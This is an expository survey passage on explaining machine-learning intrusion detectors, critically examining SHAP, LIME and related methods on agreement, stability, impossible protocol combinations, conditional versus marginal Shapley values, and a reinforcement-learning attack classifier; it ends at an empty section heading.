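If explainers disagree because several features carry the same information, removing redundant features before training might make the explainers agree more. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested this with SHAP and LIME in *I Choose You*. They compared six ways of choosing ten features, along with random choice and no selection. They counted a feature as a match only if both explainers ranked it in their top five and gave it the same sign.

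They began with synthetic data containing five useful features and added up to 50 more. When the extra features were exact copies, the best method grouped correlated features and kept one from each group. A simpler method, which scored each feature separately, did worse than no selection because it sometimes kept a strong feature and several of its copies, leaving SHAP and LIME with no good basis for ranking one copy above another. But when the extra features were pure noise, grouping by correlation reduced agreement, because each noisy feature formed its own group and the method kept some of them.

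One result shows why agreement is a poor target, since it can rise when the detector gets worse. When the extra features were all useful, random selection produced the best ordered agreement but much lower accuracy. Dietz and colleagues suggest that random selection often left the detector with one good feature and several weak ones, so both explainers easily found the good one.

On real traffic, feature selection produced small and inconsistent gains in agreement. For CIC-IDS2017, cutting about 70 features to ten usually raised agreement only slightly, and the selection method that raised it most for the neural network also lowered the F1 score by about 5 percent. On Edge-IIoTset, where SHAP and LIME already agreed well, selection sometimes lowered agreement. Dietz and colleagues also show that correlated features are not necessarily redundant. They trained a linear regression to predict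 the sum of two highly correlated inputs. Its mean squared error was 0.53 with the first input alone, 69.8 with the second alone, and 0 with both.

A more basic limitation of feature selection is that it requires a new detector, so it doesn't explain the old detector's alerts. Suppose the port and the time-to-live always change together, and the engineer keeps only the port. SHAP and LIME will then correctly agree that the new detector relies on the port, but the old detector may have relied on the time-to-live. Removing duplicate features is sensible when designing a detector, but the resulting agreement can't validate explanations of the previous one.

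### The same explainer, run again

LIME and KernelSHAP both draw random samples, so two runs on the same alert can give different answers. Kumar and Thing measured this variation by the overlap between top-ten lists, but their conclusion about whether TRUSTEE or SHAP is more stable contradicts their table of results. Their study therefore gives no good reason to prefer TRUSTEE or SHAP for stability.

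For LIME the evidence is more detailed. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, explained four detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They replaced LIME's usual linear model with a decision tree or a random forest and drew the altered copies from five different probability distributions. Each explanation used 5,000 copies, and they repeated each one 30 times. They measured stability with the Jaccard similarity of two top-ten lists A and B,

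J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of shared features by the number of different features on the two lists together. It is a harsher measure than the overlap that Kumar and Thing used. Two lists that share five of their ten features have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33.

The most stable combination reached 0.99. The linear model often fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.047 in one case, while the decision tree came close to 1.0 under several distributions. But the tree could reproduce the detector's outputs almost exactly and still rank the features differently from one run to the next. With copies drawn from a Gaussian distribution, its R² was about 1.0, but its stability when explaining another decision tree was 0.71, which corresponds to about eight shared features out of ten.

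The R² may be misleadingly high. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe calculating it on the altered copies, which are typically the ones LIME uses to fit its model. A decision tree with no depth limit can memorise 5,000 copies and score 1.0 without learning anything general about the detector. Fresh copies would be a fairer test. The experiment also covered only three flows, each from a different class, so it is better evidence that LIME's settings matter than that any particular setting is best for intrusion detection.

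Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe two easier ways to make LIME repeatable. DLIME replaces the random copies with a fixed cluster of training records, and S-LIME keeps adding samples until the explanation settles. DLIME gives nearly the same answer each time, but it can fit the detector less well because the cluster may be small. Fixing the random seed would give identical answers on every run without making any of them more accurate. S-LIME is more useful because the extra samples reduce random error, but they can't correct an unsuitable neighbourhood or a linear model that is too simple.

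### Small changes to the flow

Even an explainer with no randomness can be unstable under small changes to its input. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested this stability with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest input change that changes the model's predicted label. The study compared the top ten features before and after the attack for 100 flows from each of three datasets.

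| Dataset | SHAP, mean overlap | LIME, mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.45 | 0.85 |

LIME was more stable on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. The datasets themselves are harder to compare. Random top-ten lists would share few entries on N-BaIoT, which has 115 features, but more than half their entries on a dataset with 19. On Edge-IIoTset, the attack seldom changed the label, so the high overlap there may partly reflect the attack's failure.

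A larger difficulty is that DeepFool tries to change the detector's decision. If a flow moves from "attack" to "benign", the reasons may well have changed too, and an explainer that returned the old list of features could be wrong. The study also checked how often an explainer's top features included at least one that DeepFool had altered. This happened more often with SHAP than with LIME, although LIME was the more stable method.

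This second result is suggestive but not conclusive. The study scaled DeepFool's change from zero to full size and reported that SHAP's matches increased as the change grew. But scaling a change doesn't alter which features it affects, so the study must have ignored changes below some size that it does not specify. The study also added a meaningless feature before training, and LIME ranked this feature highly after the attack. That looks like a failure of LIME, but the study did not confirm that the detector did not use the feature.

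A faithful explanation can change sharply even when the detector's output stays the same. Suppose a detector raises an alert if the packet rate is above 100 or the number of failed connections is above 20. One flow has a rate of 101 with 20 failures, and another has a rate of 100 with 21 failures. The flows are almost identical and both raise an alert, but the rate alone triggers the first and the failures alone trigger the second. An explainer that gave the same reason for both would be more stable but less faithful.

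### Why matching explanations can both be wrong

Two correct methods can disagree because they use different baselines or divide credit between features differently, so disagreement does not show that either is unfaithful. Agreement does not show that methods are faithful either. For example, conditional Shapley values gave the port half the credit for the score of a detector that used only the time-to-live. Two programs that calculate these values would agree, but this would show only that both had done the calculation correctly.

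Repeatability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because fixing the random seed makes an explainer repeatable whether or not it is faithful. Faithful explanations can also differ between runs. For the SYN alert, a counterfactual explainer may lower the rate on one run and clear the flag on the next, and both answers are correct. Rankings can change even when the attributions barely do. If five of Kitsune's time windows have nearly equal attributions, a tiny sampling error can change which one comes first.

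Instability in the attribution values is more serious. If two runs give a feature attributions of 0.2 and 0.8 for the same alert, output and baseline, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 or more. An engineer should therefore repeat any explanation that relies on sampling and distrust it if the attributions vary widely. Consistent attributions can still be wrong, because every run may share the same error. Sarpong and Commey note that attackers can also manipulate explanations to produce almost any attribution they want while barely changing the prediction.

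Agreement between methods can still suggest what to test. *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (Fu, 2026) trained a neural network to detect attacks on a car's internal network and explained it with both SHAP and TRUSTEE. Both methods indicated that the detector mainly used the timing of messages. For attacks that abuse the car's diagnostic protocol, both also suggested that the detector used the network interface carrying the messages as a shortcut. SHAP and TRUSTEE work very differently, so this finding is unlikely to be an artifact of one method, though the same correlations in the data could mislead both. Changing the recorded interface while keeping the timing fixed would show whether the detector depends on the interface.

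## What goes wrong when an explainer tests a detector on traffic that cannot exist?

Most explainers change some of a flow's features and leave the rest. This can produce a flow that no network could carry, because protocols and arithmetic tie many features together. For example, only TCP packets have a SYN flag. If an explainer changes only the protocol of a TCP alert to UDP, the other common transport protocol, it creates a UDP flow with a SYN flag. The detector receives only numbers, so it returns a score anyway, and the explainer uses that score like any other.

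Summary statistics cause similar trouble. If the packets in an alert average 800 bytes and the largest is 1,500 bytes, an explainer that replaces only the maximum with 90 bytes from a background flow leaves the mean far above the maximum. Integrated Gradients can produce fractional protocols. Detectors often store the protocol as several columns, with a 1 in the column for the protocol in use and 0 in the others. Halfway along a straight line from a UDP baseline to a TCP alert, both columns hold 0.5, and an all-zeros baseline has no protocol.

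The training data contain no such flows, so training gives the detector no reason to score them one way or another.

### Two detectors that agree on all possible traffic

Let p be 1 if a flow uses TCP and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if the SYN flag is present. One detector computes f = p × s, and another computes g = s.

| Flow (p, s) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): not TCP, no SYN | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0): TCP, no SYN | 0 | 0 |
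| (1, 1): TCP with SYN | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1): impossible | 0 | 1 |

To explain the alert (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), SHAP switches the two features in both orders. If the protocol p changes first, the flow passes through (1, 0), and the SYN flag s gets all the credit under both detectors. If s changes first, the flow passes through (0, 1), where f is still 0 but g is already 1, so the credit goes to p under f and to s under g. Averaged over the two orders, p and s each get 0.5 under f, while p gets 0 and s gets 1 under g.

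No test on real traffic could tell these detectors apart, yet their explanations differ. Each explanation is correct about its formula, since f multiplies by p and g doesn't use it. Such an explanation would be useful to an engineer who had written the rules by hand. But if the detector was trained, f and g fit the data equally well, and something as arbitrary as the initial weights may have determined which one training produced. When an analyst reads that TCP accounts for half the alert, that figure depends partly on the detector's output for a flow that nobody can send.

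### The rule-valid set

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues call this problem domain blindness. An explainer is domain-blind for an alert if changing the detector's replies on rule-breaking flows alone could change the explanation. They use four kinds of rule:

- Domain rules limit each feature's values, so durations can't be negative.
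- Order rules compare features, so the maximum packet length must be at least the mean.
- Gate rules depend on the protocol, so TCP flags must be 0 outside TCP.
- Derived-field rules require arithmetic to hold, so a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

The rule-valid set contains every record that passes all of them:

V = { x : r(x) = 1 for every rule r },

where r(x) is 1 if the record x obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

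Their main theorem says that if two detectors give identical replies to every query in V, an explainer that sends only such queries must return the same explanation for both, given the same alert and random seed. The proof runs the explainer on the two detectors side by side. The first query is the same in both runs because the explainer hasn't received any replies yet. That query lies in V, so both detectors give the same reply, and the explainer therefore chooses the same second query. Repeating this step shows that the two runs are identical. Conversely, if a reply to a query outside V can influence the result, the detector's behaviour on valid flows isn't enough to determine the explanation. In the SYN example, (0, 1) is the query to which f and g give different replies.

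For explainers that draw random samples, El-Mahmoud and colleagues derive a bound:

P(the explanations differ) ≤ min(Λ_f, Λ_g),

where Λ is the probability that a run on the detector includes at least one rule-breaking query. The bound is useful only if such queries are very rare. If each of 1,000 independent queries has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, Λ is above 99.99 percent.

In the theorem, "replies" means everything the explainer obtains from the detector, including gradients. Suppose the rules require a feature v to be 0. A detector that always outputs 0 and one that outputs v then agree on every valid flow. But their gradients with respect to v are 0 and 1 respectively, because a gradient measures how the output would change if v moved slightly away from 0. An explainer that uses gradients can therefore give different explanations for the two detectors even if it queries them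 only on valid flows.

The theorem also covers measures of faithfulness, since a deletion test queries the detector too. Suppose an explanation of the alert (1, 1) ranks the protocol, p, first. Deleting p gives the impossible flow (0, 1), and then deleting s gives (0, 0). The detector outputs for these three inputs are 1, 0, 0 for f and 1, 1, 0 for g, so the deletion score, their mean, is 0.33 for f and 0.67 for g. Lower is better, so the same ranking looks twice as good for f, and the difference comes entirely from the impossible flow.

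### How the audit changed four explainers

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Two of these versions use a repair routine that puts values back in range, restores the order of the statistics, sets TCP-only fields to 0 for non-TCP traffic and recalculates derived fields.

| Explainer | Ordinary version | Protocol-aware version |
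|---|---|---|
| LIME | Adds Gaussian noise to the flow | Draws a protocol from the training data, draws other discrete features from records with that protocol, adds noise to continuous features, then repairs the result |
| SHAP | Fills in absent features from background records | Uses only benign background records; KernelSHAP also repairs each filled-in flow |
| Integrated Gradients | Follows a straight line from all zeros | Starts from a training record near the detector's threshold, changes the continuous features gradually, then switches the discrete ones group by group |
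| DeepLIFT | Uses all zeros as the baseline | Uses a training record near the threshold |

The guarantee is weaker for the last two methods because they have no repair step. In the new version of Integrated Gradients, using a real baseline record removes fractional protocols, but the path still passes through a flow that combines the alert's continuous features with the baseline's discrete ones. If the alert is TCP, the baseline is UDP, and the detector treats the number of SYN packets as continuous, that flow is UDP with SYN packets, which cannot exist. TreeSHAP and its counterpart for neural networks, DeepSHAP, also lack the repair step and change only the background.

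Even a repaired flow may be unrealistic. The repaired LIME draws its discrete features separately, so it can obey every declared rule and still combine values that never occur together. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish obeying the rules from resembling recorded traffic and from being a record that some actual sequence of packets could produce. They did not test either of these two stricter standards.

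### What changed in the results

The audit compared ordinary LIME with a protocol-aware version in twelve cases, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (a gradient boosting program) on each of four datasets, NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Ordinary LIME returned the same top features on every run in all six cases on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In those six, the protocol-aware version's overlap between runs ranged from 0.39 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.575.

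Repeatability rose in the other six cases, from a mean of 0.31 to 0.58. The new LIME was therefore about equally repeatable in both groups, while the old one was either perfect or poor. The perfect scores are a little suspicious because LIME draws random samples. A fixed random seed could have produced them, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the seeds. They also changed the sampling and added the repair at the same time, so the experiment shows that repeatability depends on how LIME builds its copies, but not that impossible flows caused the difference.

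The faithfulness test replaced the top-ranked features with average values and correlated the attributions with the drop in score. LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with the neural network. It fell from 0.49 to −0.30 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but rose from −0.05 to 0.20 on NSL-KDD. The ranking of the neural network's explainers by average correlation across the four datasets also changed.

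| Explainer | Ordinary version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

This result does not show that avoiding impossible flows made LIME less faithful, because the test itself can create impossible flows. It inserts average values without repairing them, and an average can break the rules as easily as any other replacement. If 80 percent of flows use TCP, the average value of the TCP column is 0.8, but a real flow can only have a 0 or a 1 there. An explainer that has learned how the detector treats impossible flows may have an advantage on a test that uses them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the explainers or the test broke the rules, so it is unknown how much of the change this advantage accounts for.

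The protocol-aware versions helped more clearly when an attack altered the input. The researchers changed flows to fool the neural network, repaired them, and compared the attributions before and after. Average similarity (1 means identical) rose from −0.02 to 0.45 with DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 with Integrated Gradients. Similarity dropped with SHAP and LIME, the two methods with a repair step, so the gains probably came from the new baseline rather than from keeping queries valid. The new versions were also slower, with LIME taking about 1.7 seconds per explanation instead of about 0.1 seconds.

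### Credit for features that the detector never reads

Repairing flows can make an explanation less faithful. In the SYN example, the repair turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), where both detectors return 0. KernelSHAP then assigns 0.5 to each feature for both f and g, as the theorem requires. But g doesn't use the protocol, and ordinary SHAP correctly assigned the protocol 0.

Conditional Shapley values also avoid impossible flows, because they average the scores of real records that match the present features. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating them, argues that a detector's output on implausible combinations of features matters little in practice. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise, ManifoldShap. It fills in absent features as the marginal calculation does, but discards the resulting records that fall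 outside a chosen region of plausible inputs.

The four calculations can be compared on ten background records: five that don't use TCP, three TCP flows without a SYN flag and two with one. Their average score is 0.2 and the alert scores 1, so each method divides the difference of 0.8 between the protocol and the SYN flag. The table lists the protocol's attribution first and the SYN flag's second.

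| Calculation | f = p × s | g = s |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.25, 0.55 | 0, 0.80 |
| Marginal with repair | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.25, 0.55 |
| Conditional | 0.10, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.70 |
| ManifoldShap | 0, 0.80 | 0, 0.80 |

Only the marginal calculation distinguishes the detectors. The conditional calculation gives the protocol credit under g because TCP flows are more likely than other flows to have a SYN flag. ManifoldShap gives the right result for g, but for f it gives no credit to a feature that f multiplies by.

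No explanation method removes this conflict entirely. Suppose each record has a SYN flag and a count of SYN packets, and the count is above zero exactly when the flag is set. One detector reads only the flag, and another checks only whether the count is above zero. They give the same score on every possible flow, so an explainer that uses only those scores must give both detectors the same explanation. If its attributions add up to the change in score, the explainer must credit at least one detector with using a feature that the detector never reads.

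Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values, which they call interventional. Observing that a flow uses TCP changes what one should expect its other features to be, but setting the detector's TCP input to 1 leaves the other inputs unchanged, because a program's inputs are just numbers that someone can set. In their view, an explanation of the program should set inputs this way, even if no real flow matches the result. They therefore reject Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP but approve of the marginal calculation that usually replaces it.

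In practice, explainers often credit features that the model does not read. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and conditional Shapley values gave credit to all seven. Users sometimes want that credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that it can reveal a proxy, a feature that stands in for another that the model is not supposed to use. An engineer who removed the time-to-live from a detector's inputs might want to know whether other features still carry the same information.

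Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between conditional and marginal values depends on the purpose. In a simulation with real gene measurements, conditional values found more of the genes that determined the outcome. In a loan model, changing the features that marginal values ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional ranking. The loan result is less informative than it looks, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, which is also how they ran the test. Still, their distinction fits intrusion detection well. A researcher studying what attacks look like can use conditional values, but an engineer who wants to know what a detector computed needs marginal ones.

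Conditional values also depend on how many versions of a feature the data contain. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove that if m features carry the same information and the detector reads only one of them, each gets 1/m of the credit. If Kitsune's five time windows carried identical information for some statistic, and the detector read only one window, that window would get a fifth of the credit. They also show that the credit for a feature the detector doesn't read can change sign with the data. If a detector read only the time-to-live, port 3389 would get positive credit in data where it mostly carries attacks and negative credit in data where it mostly carries benign traffic.

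The experiment by Mohseni and colleagues supports the theory less than they suggest. They added exact copies of 20 features to a malware dataset, and the original features lost 49.5 percent of their attribution, close to the predicted half. But a tree can split on a copied feature only if it was trained with that feature. Mohseni and colleagues themselves explain the results by how the two tree-building programs choose among duplicates. If the new detectors used the copies, a faithful explainer should have assigned some attribution to them.

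Marginal values have the opposite weakness, because they can depend on how the model behaves where there is almost no data. Taufiq and colleagues compared methods on two features with a correlation of 0.85. When the model used only the first feature, marginal values ranked it higher for all 500 inputs, while conditional values ranked the unused feature higher for more than 30 percent of inputs and ManifoldShap for 4 percent. They then made the model use the second feature, but only outside a region that held an estimated 99.9 percent of the data. Marginal values ranked the second feature higher for more than half the inputs, compared with about 10 percent for ManifoldShap.

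Apart from sampling error, a nonzero marginal value shows that the detector uses the feature, though perhaps only on flows that can't exist, whereas a feature can have a nonzero conditional value even if the detector never uses it. Analysts' preferences can't settle the choice between the two values either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one variant of SHAP the clearest, but that variant draws every absent feature separately and so produces even more impossible combinations than the usual marginal calculation.

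### HiFi-XAI's learned replacements

Conditional values are hard to calculate for network traffic because few records match exactly. If no background record shares any of an alert's values, averaging over matching records gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the detector does. Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026), in *HiFi-XAI*, deal with this by learning a model of the traffic. For each alert, the system finds similar training records and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes the records as a blend of five bell-shaped clusters. It then draws replacements for absent features from the mixture and calculates Shapley values. (HiFi-XAI also turns the result into written text.)

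The paper's definition is conditional, but its printed algorithm draws complete records from the mixture without regard to the features that are present, then overwrites those features with the alert's values. This is a marginal calculation with a local background. If the similar records include both TCP and UDP flows, the algorithm can attach a SYN flag to a UDP flow. A Gaussian mixture also produces continuous values, so it can return a fractional protocol or a negative duration unless the software rounds them. The objection to conditional values largely does not apply to the printed algorithm, because changing a feature that the detector never reads has no effect on the score beyond sampling noise. The objection applies in full if the software follows the definition.

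Awasthi and colleagues tested the method by removing the 30 features it ranked highest and measuring how much recall fell, averaged over attack types. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest's recall fell by 0.0735, compared with 0.0002 when the features were ranked by SHAP. On CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, recall fell by 0.6293 with the method's ranking and 0.0099 with SHAP's.

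These gaps are large, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The SHAP figures come from separate detectors that Awasthi and colleagues rebuilt from other researchers' descriptions, and the detectors' recall differed before any features were removed. Removing the top 30 features took out almost two thirds of the 46 in CICIoT2023, and there was no random control. The paper also doesn't specify whether the detectors were retrained after the removal. If they were, a method that spreads credit over interchangeable features would have an advantage, because its top 30 would include the substitutes that a retrained detector needs. The test would then favour HiFi-XAI for spreading credit in this way, even though doing so can make conditional values unfaithful.

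On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, one run of HiFi-XAI took 71 seconds for CICIoT2023 and 125 seconds for CIC-IDS2017, but used less than 17 megabytes of memory. A more direct test of its faithfulness would use a detector that ignores one of two closely related features. If HiFi-XAI still assigned substantial importance to the ignored feature, that would show it was describing the traffic instead of the detector.

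## What did SHAP show about an intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model, called an agent, observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase its reward. In *Post-Hoc Categorization Based on Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Larriva-Novo, Pérez Miguel and colleagues (2024) trained such an agent on intrusion data, explained it with SHAP, and used the explanations to suggest filtering rules for security tools. They knew of no earlier attempt to explain a reinforcement learning classifier of this kind.

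### An agent that only names attacks

Larriva-Novo and colleagues used the smaller version of UNSW-NB15, which UNSW divides into 175,341 training records and 82,332 test records. They removed all the normal traffic, so their agent never decides whether a flow is malicious. For each flow, it chooses one of nine actions, which are the dataset's attack categories: analysis, backdoor, denial of service, exploits, fuzzers, generic, reconnaissance, shellcode and worms. It would label even an ordinary web request as an attack. SHAP can therefore explain why the agent chose "analysis" over the other eight categories, but not why a flow looked like an attack.

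The categories are not well defined. They come from the records of the program that generated the traffic, according to FKIE-CAD's *unsw nb15*. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that the dataset's documentation does not describe the types of attack or their parameters. The category that Larriva-Novo and colleagues explain in most detail, "Analysis", is therefore defined only by which traffic has that label in the program's records.

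They ranked the features with a random forest and built versions of the data with the top 10, 14 and 28. They also made a copy of each version with SMOTE, which adds synthetic records of rare classes by interpolating between real ones. The agent they later explained used the 28-feature version with SMOTE.

Larriva-Novo and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. The policy is a neural network that assigns a flow a probability for each of nine categories. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over an episode, a series of states and actions, but here each episode contained one record and one action. They reasoned that the records had no order in time and that labelling one had no effect on the next, so with longer episodes the agent would have looked for connections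 that did not exist.

### Why one-step reinforcement learning is classification

Let π(c | x) be the probability that the policy gives to category c for flow x, and let y be the correct category. Larriva-Novo and colleagues don't state how much a correct answer earned, but the natural choice is 1 for the correct category and 0 for any other. The expected reward for one flow is then

Σ_c π(c | x) × reward(c) = π(y | x),

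because every other term is zero. Maximising the average reward means maximising the average probability of the correct category, which is the expected accuracy of an agent that picks categories at random according to π. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give 2π(y | x) − 1, which has the same maximum.

An ordinary neural classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, which is the same as maximising the average of log π(y | x). The two methods change the network's weights in these directions:

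Reward: average of ∇π(y | x)

Cross-entropy: average of ∇log π(y | x) = average of ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Both push up the probability of the correct category, but cross-entropy divides each flow's push by that probability. Compared with reward training, it gives a flow whose correct category has probability 0.1 nine times as much extra weight as one at 0.9.

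Jaeger and Geiger (2023) use this relationship to teach reinforcement learning in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describing supervised learning as the case in which every episode has length one. The difference in weighting can still affect how well training works. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an ImageNet classifier both ways. Cross-entropy produced steady gains, while training by reward made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy. An agent with nine categories is much more likely to guess correctly at the start, so this problem should affect it less.

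PPO also learns from less information than an ordinary classifier does. It receives only the reward for the category it chose, so a wrong guess doesn't reveal which category was right. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between classification and one-step problems, called contextual bandits, with a reward of 0 or 1. Such problems are simpler than full reinforcement learning because they have no state transitions or delayed consequences (*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, 2026).

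These differences affect which policy the training finds, but the finished policy is still a classifier that takes one flow and returns nine probabilities. It doesn't plan ahead or predict later traffic, so SHAP doesn't have to explain either. The study is useful evidence about explaining a neural network that classifies attacks, but it doesn't show that SHAP can explain a detector whose actions affect what happens next.

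### How well the agent classified attacks

The table shows the version of each model with the highest F1 score. Precision, recall and F1 are macro averages, calculated for each of the nine categories and then averaged, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Model | Features | SMOTE | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10 | No | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.80 (as printed) |
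| Random forest | 10 | No | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| XGBoost | 10 | No | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary neural network | 28 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| PPO agent | 28 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The decision tree's reported F1 score of 0.80 must be a mistake. For any one category, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is never greater than their ordinary average. The macro F1 therefore cannot exceed (0.69 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.63. The tree's accuracy is also 0.80, so someone probably copied the wrong number. Larriva-Novo and colleagues recommend XGBoost as the model with the best metrics, which would make no sense if the tree's F1 were 0.80.

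The ordinary neural network is the fairest comparison for the agent. It had the same number of features, also used SMOTE, and had two layers of 64 units, which Larriva-Novo and colleagues chose to match the agent's default network. The agent scored 0.02 lower on both accuracy and F1, as expected if the two were learning nearly the same task and the agent had less information to learn from. The agent's F1 was 0.15 lower than XGBoost's, and most of that gap seems to come from the type of model and how the data was prepared, not from reinforcement learning.

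When the agent predicts a category, it is correct only about half the time, averaged over the nine categories. Even a perfect explanation of why it predicts "analysis" would therefore be a poor guide to what analysis attacks look like.

### How SHAP explained the policy

Larriva-Novo and colleagues used KernelExplainer, the SHAP software's implementation of KernelSHAP. For the baseline, they summarised the data with K-means clustering as 100 synthetic records, each representing a group of similar flows. They calculated attributions for 5,000 random flows from the test data and ranked the features for each category by the sum of their absolute attributions.

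If the summary came from the agent's own data, as seems likely, the baseline consists entirely of attacks. A positive attribution then means that a feature made "analysis" more likely than it would be for a typical mixture of attacks. The nine probabilities add up to 1, so a feature's exact Shapley values for the nine categories add up to 0, and a feature that raises the probability of one category lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount. So a feature can be strong evidence for "analysis" in these charts even if it is just as common in harmless traffic.

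The charts linked analysis attacks to the UDP protocol and low time-to-live values, exploits to low time-to-live values, and reconnaissance to small packets from the source. Larriva-Novo and colleagues add that the protocol seems enough to detect denial of service, backdoor, fuzzer and shellcode attacks. The attributions don't support that claim, because a high rank shows only that the protocol affects the output, not that it could determine the output without the other features. The protocol alone could separate these four categories only if each used different protocols.

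The time-to-live result is more believable as a description of the agent, because other detectors trained on UNSW-NB15 have relied on this feature to recognise machines. Larriva-Novo and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of malicious behaviour, but an engineer should first consider whether the agent learned how the traffic generator simulated each category.

The protocol and other features with named values dominated the ranking in all nine categories. The agent receives the protocol as several columns, and Larriva-Novo and colleagues combined the columns' attributions into one figure, which may explain some of that dominance. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that adding up such columns' attributions gives the attribution of the original feature. For example, suppose a policy outputs 1 only when the UDP column is 1, the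 TCP column is 0 and the time-to-live is low. Compared with a TCP flow that has a high time-to-live, all three inputs must change to produce a 1, so each gets 1/3 and the protocol gets 2/3 in total. If the explainer switches both protocol columns together, the protocol and the time-to-live get 1/2 each.

The extra credit comes from the policy's outputs for impossible flows, those with two protocols or none. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, found that adding up the attributions of a feature's columns can even reverse the sign of the feature's attribution, although they used conditional Shapley values. Treating the columns as one feature avoids the problem in both cases.

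### From attributions to filtering rules

An analyst cannot write a filter from a chart that only says a "low" time-to-live matters. Larriva-Novo and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that attaches numbers to the explanation. For one feature and one category, it

1. divides the feature's values into intervals,
2. finds the flows, among the 5,000, whose value falls in each interval,
3. averages the feature's attributions for that category over those flows, and
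4. returns the average for each interval.

An interval counts as a sign of a category if its average SHAP value is positive. With four intervals per feature, the signs of an analysis attack included a time-to-live below 63.75, a mean packet size from the destination below 362.75 bytes, and a count of at least 16.25 connections to the same service and address among the last 100. The protocol could be UDP or TCP, which rules out only less common protocols.

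An average can hide what happens in most flows. If four flows in an interval have attributions of +0.5 and six have −0.1, the average is

(4 × 0.5 + 6 × (−0.1)) / 10 = +0.14.

The algorithm would list the interval as a sign of the category, although the feature counted against the category in six flows out of ten. A second feature probably separates the four flows from the six, and a useful rule would have to include that second feature. Printing the share of positive attributions (40 percent in this case) beside the average would reveal the problem.

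The algorithm doesn't check which category the agent chose, so even a positive attribution in every flow would not mean that the agent chose that category. For example, a feature might raise the probability of "analysis" from 0.05 to 0.15 while "exploits" stays at 0.7.

Combining intervals into one rule is even riskier, because the algorithm examines each feature separately. Suppose a policy outputs 1 for "analysis" when a flow has either a low time-to-live or many similar connections, but not both, and the baseline has neither.

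| Low time-to-live | Many similar connections | Output for "analysis" | Attribution to time-to-live | Attribution to connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over these three flows, a low time-to-live and a high number of connections each have an average attribution of 0.5. A filter that required both would select only the third flow, which the policy does not label as analysis. Every attribution in the table is correct, so the error comes from turning the attributions into a rule.

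The cut-offs also look more precise than they are. Time-to-live ranges from 0 to 255, and 63.75 is exactly a quarter of 255, so the number seems to come from dividing the range into four equal parts, not from a point where the agent's output changes. With five intervals, the first boundary would have been 51. Larriva-Novo and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the values depends on the number of intervals.

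The time-to-live rule would be harmful as a filter. Packets from Linux and Mac computers usually start at 64, so after one hop the rule would match ordinary traffic from almost any of them. The connection rule would match visits to any busy web server. Larriva-Novo and colleagues had removed the normal traffic, so their study could not reveal either problem. They do say that rules for live use need further study for each category.

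### Does KernelSHAP rule out Q-learning?

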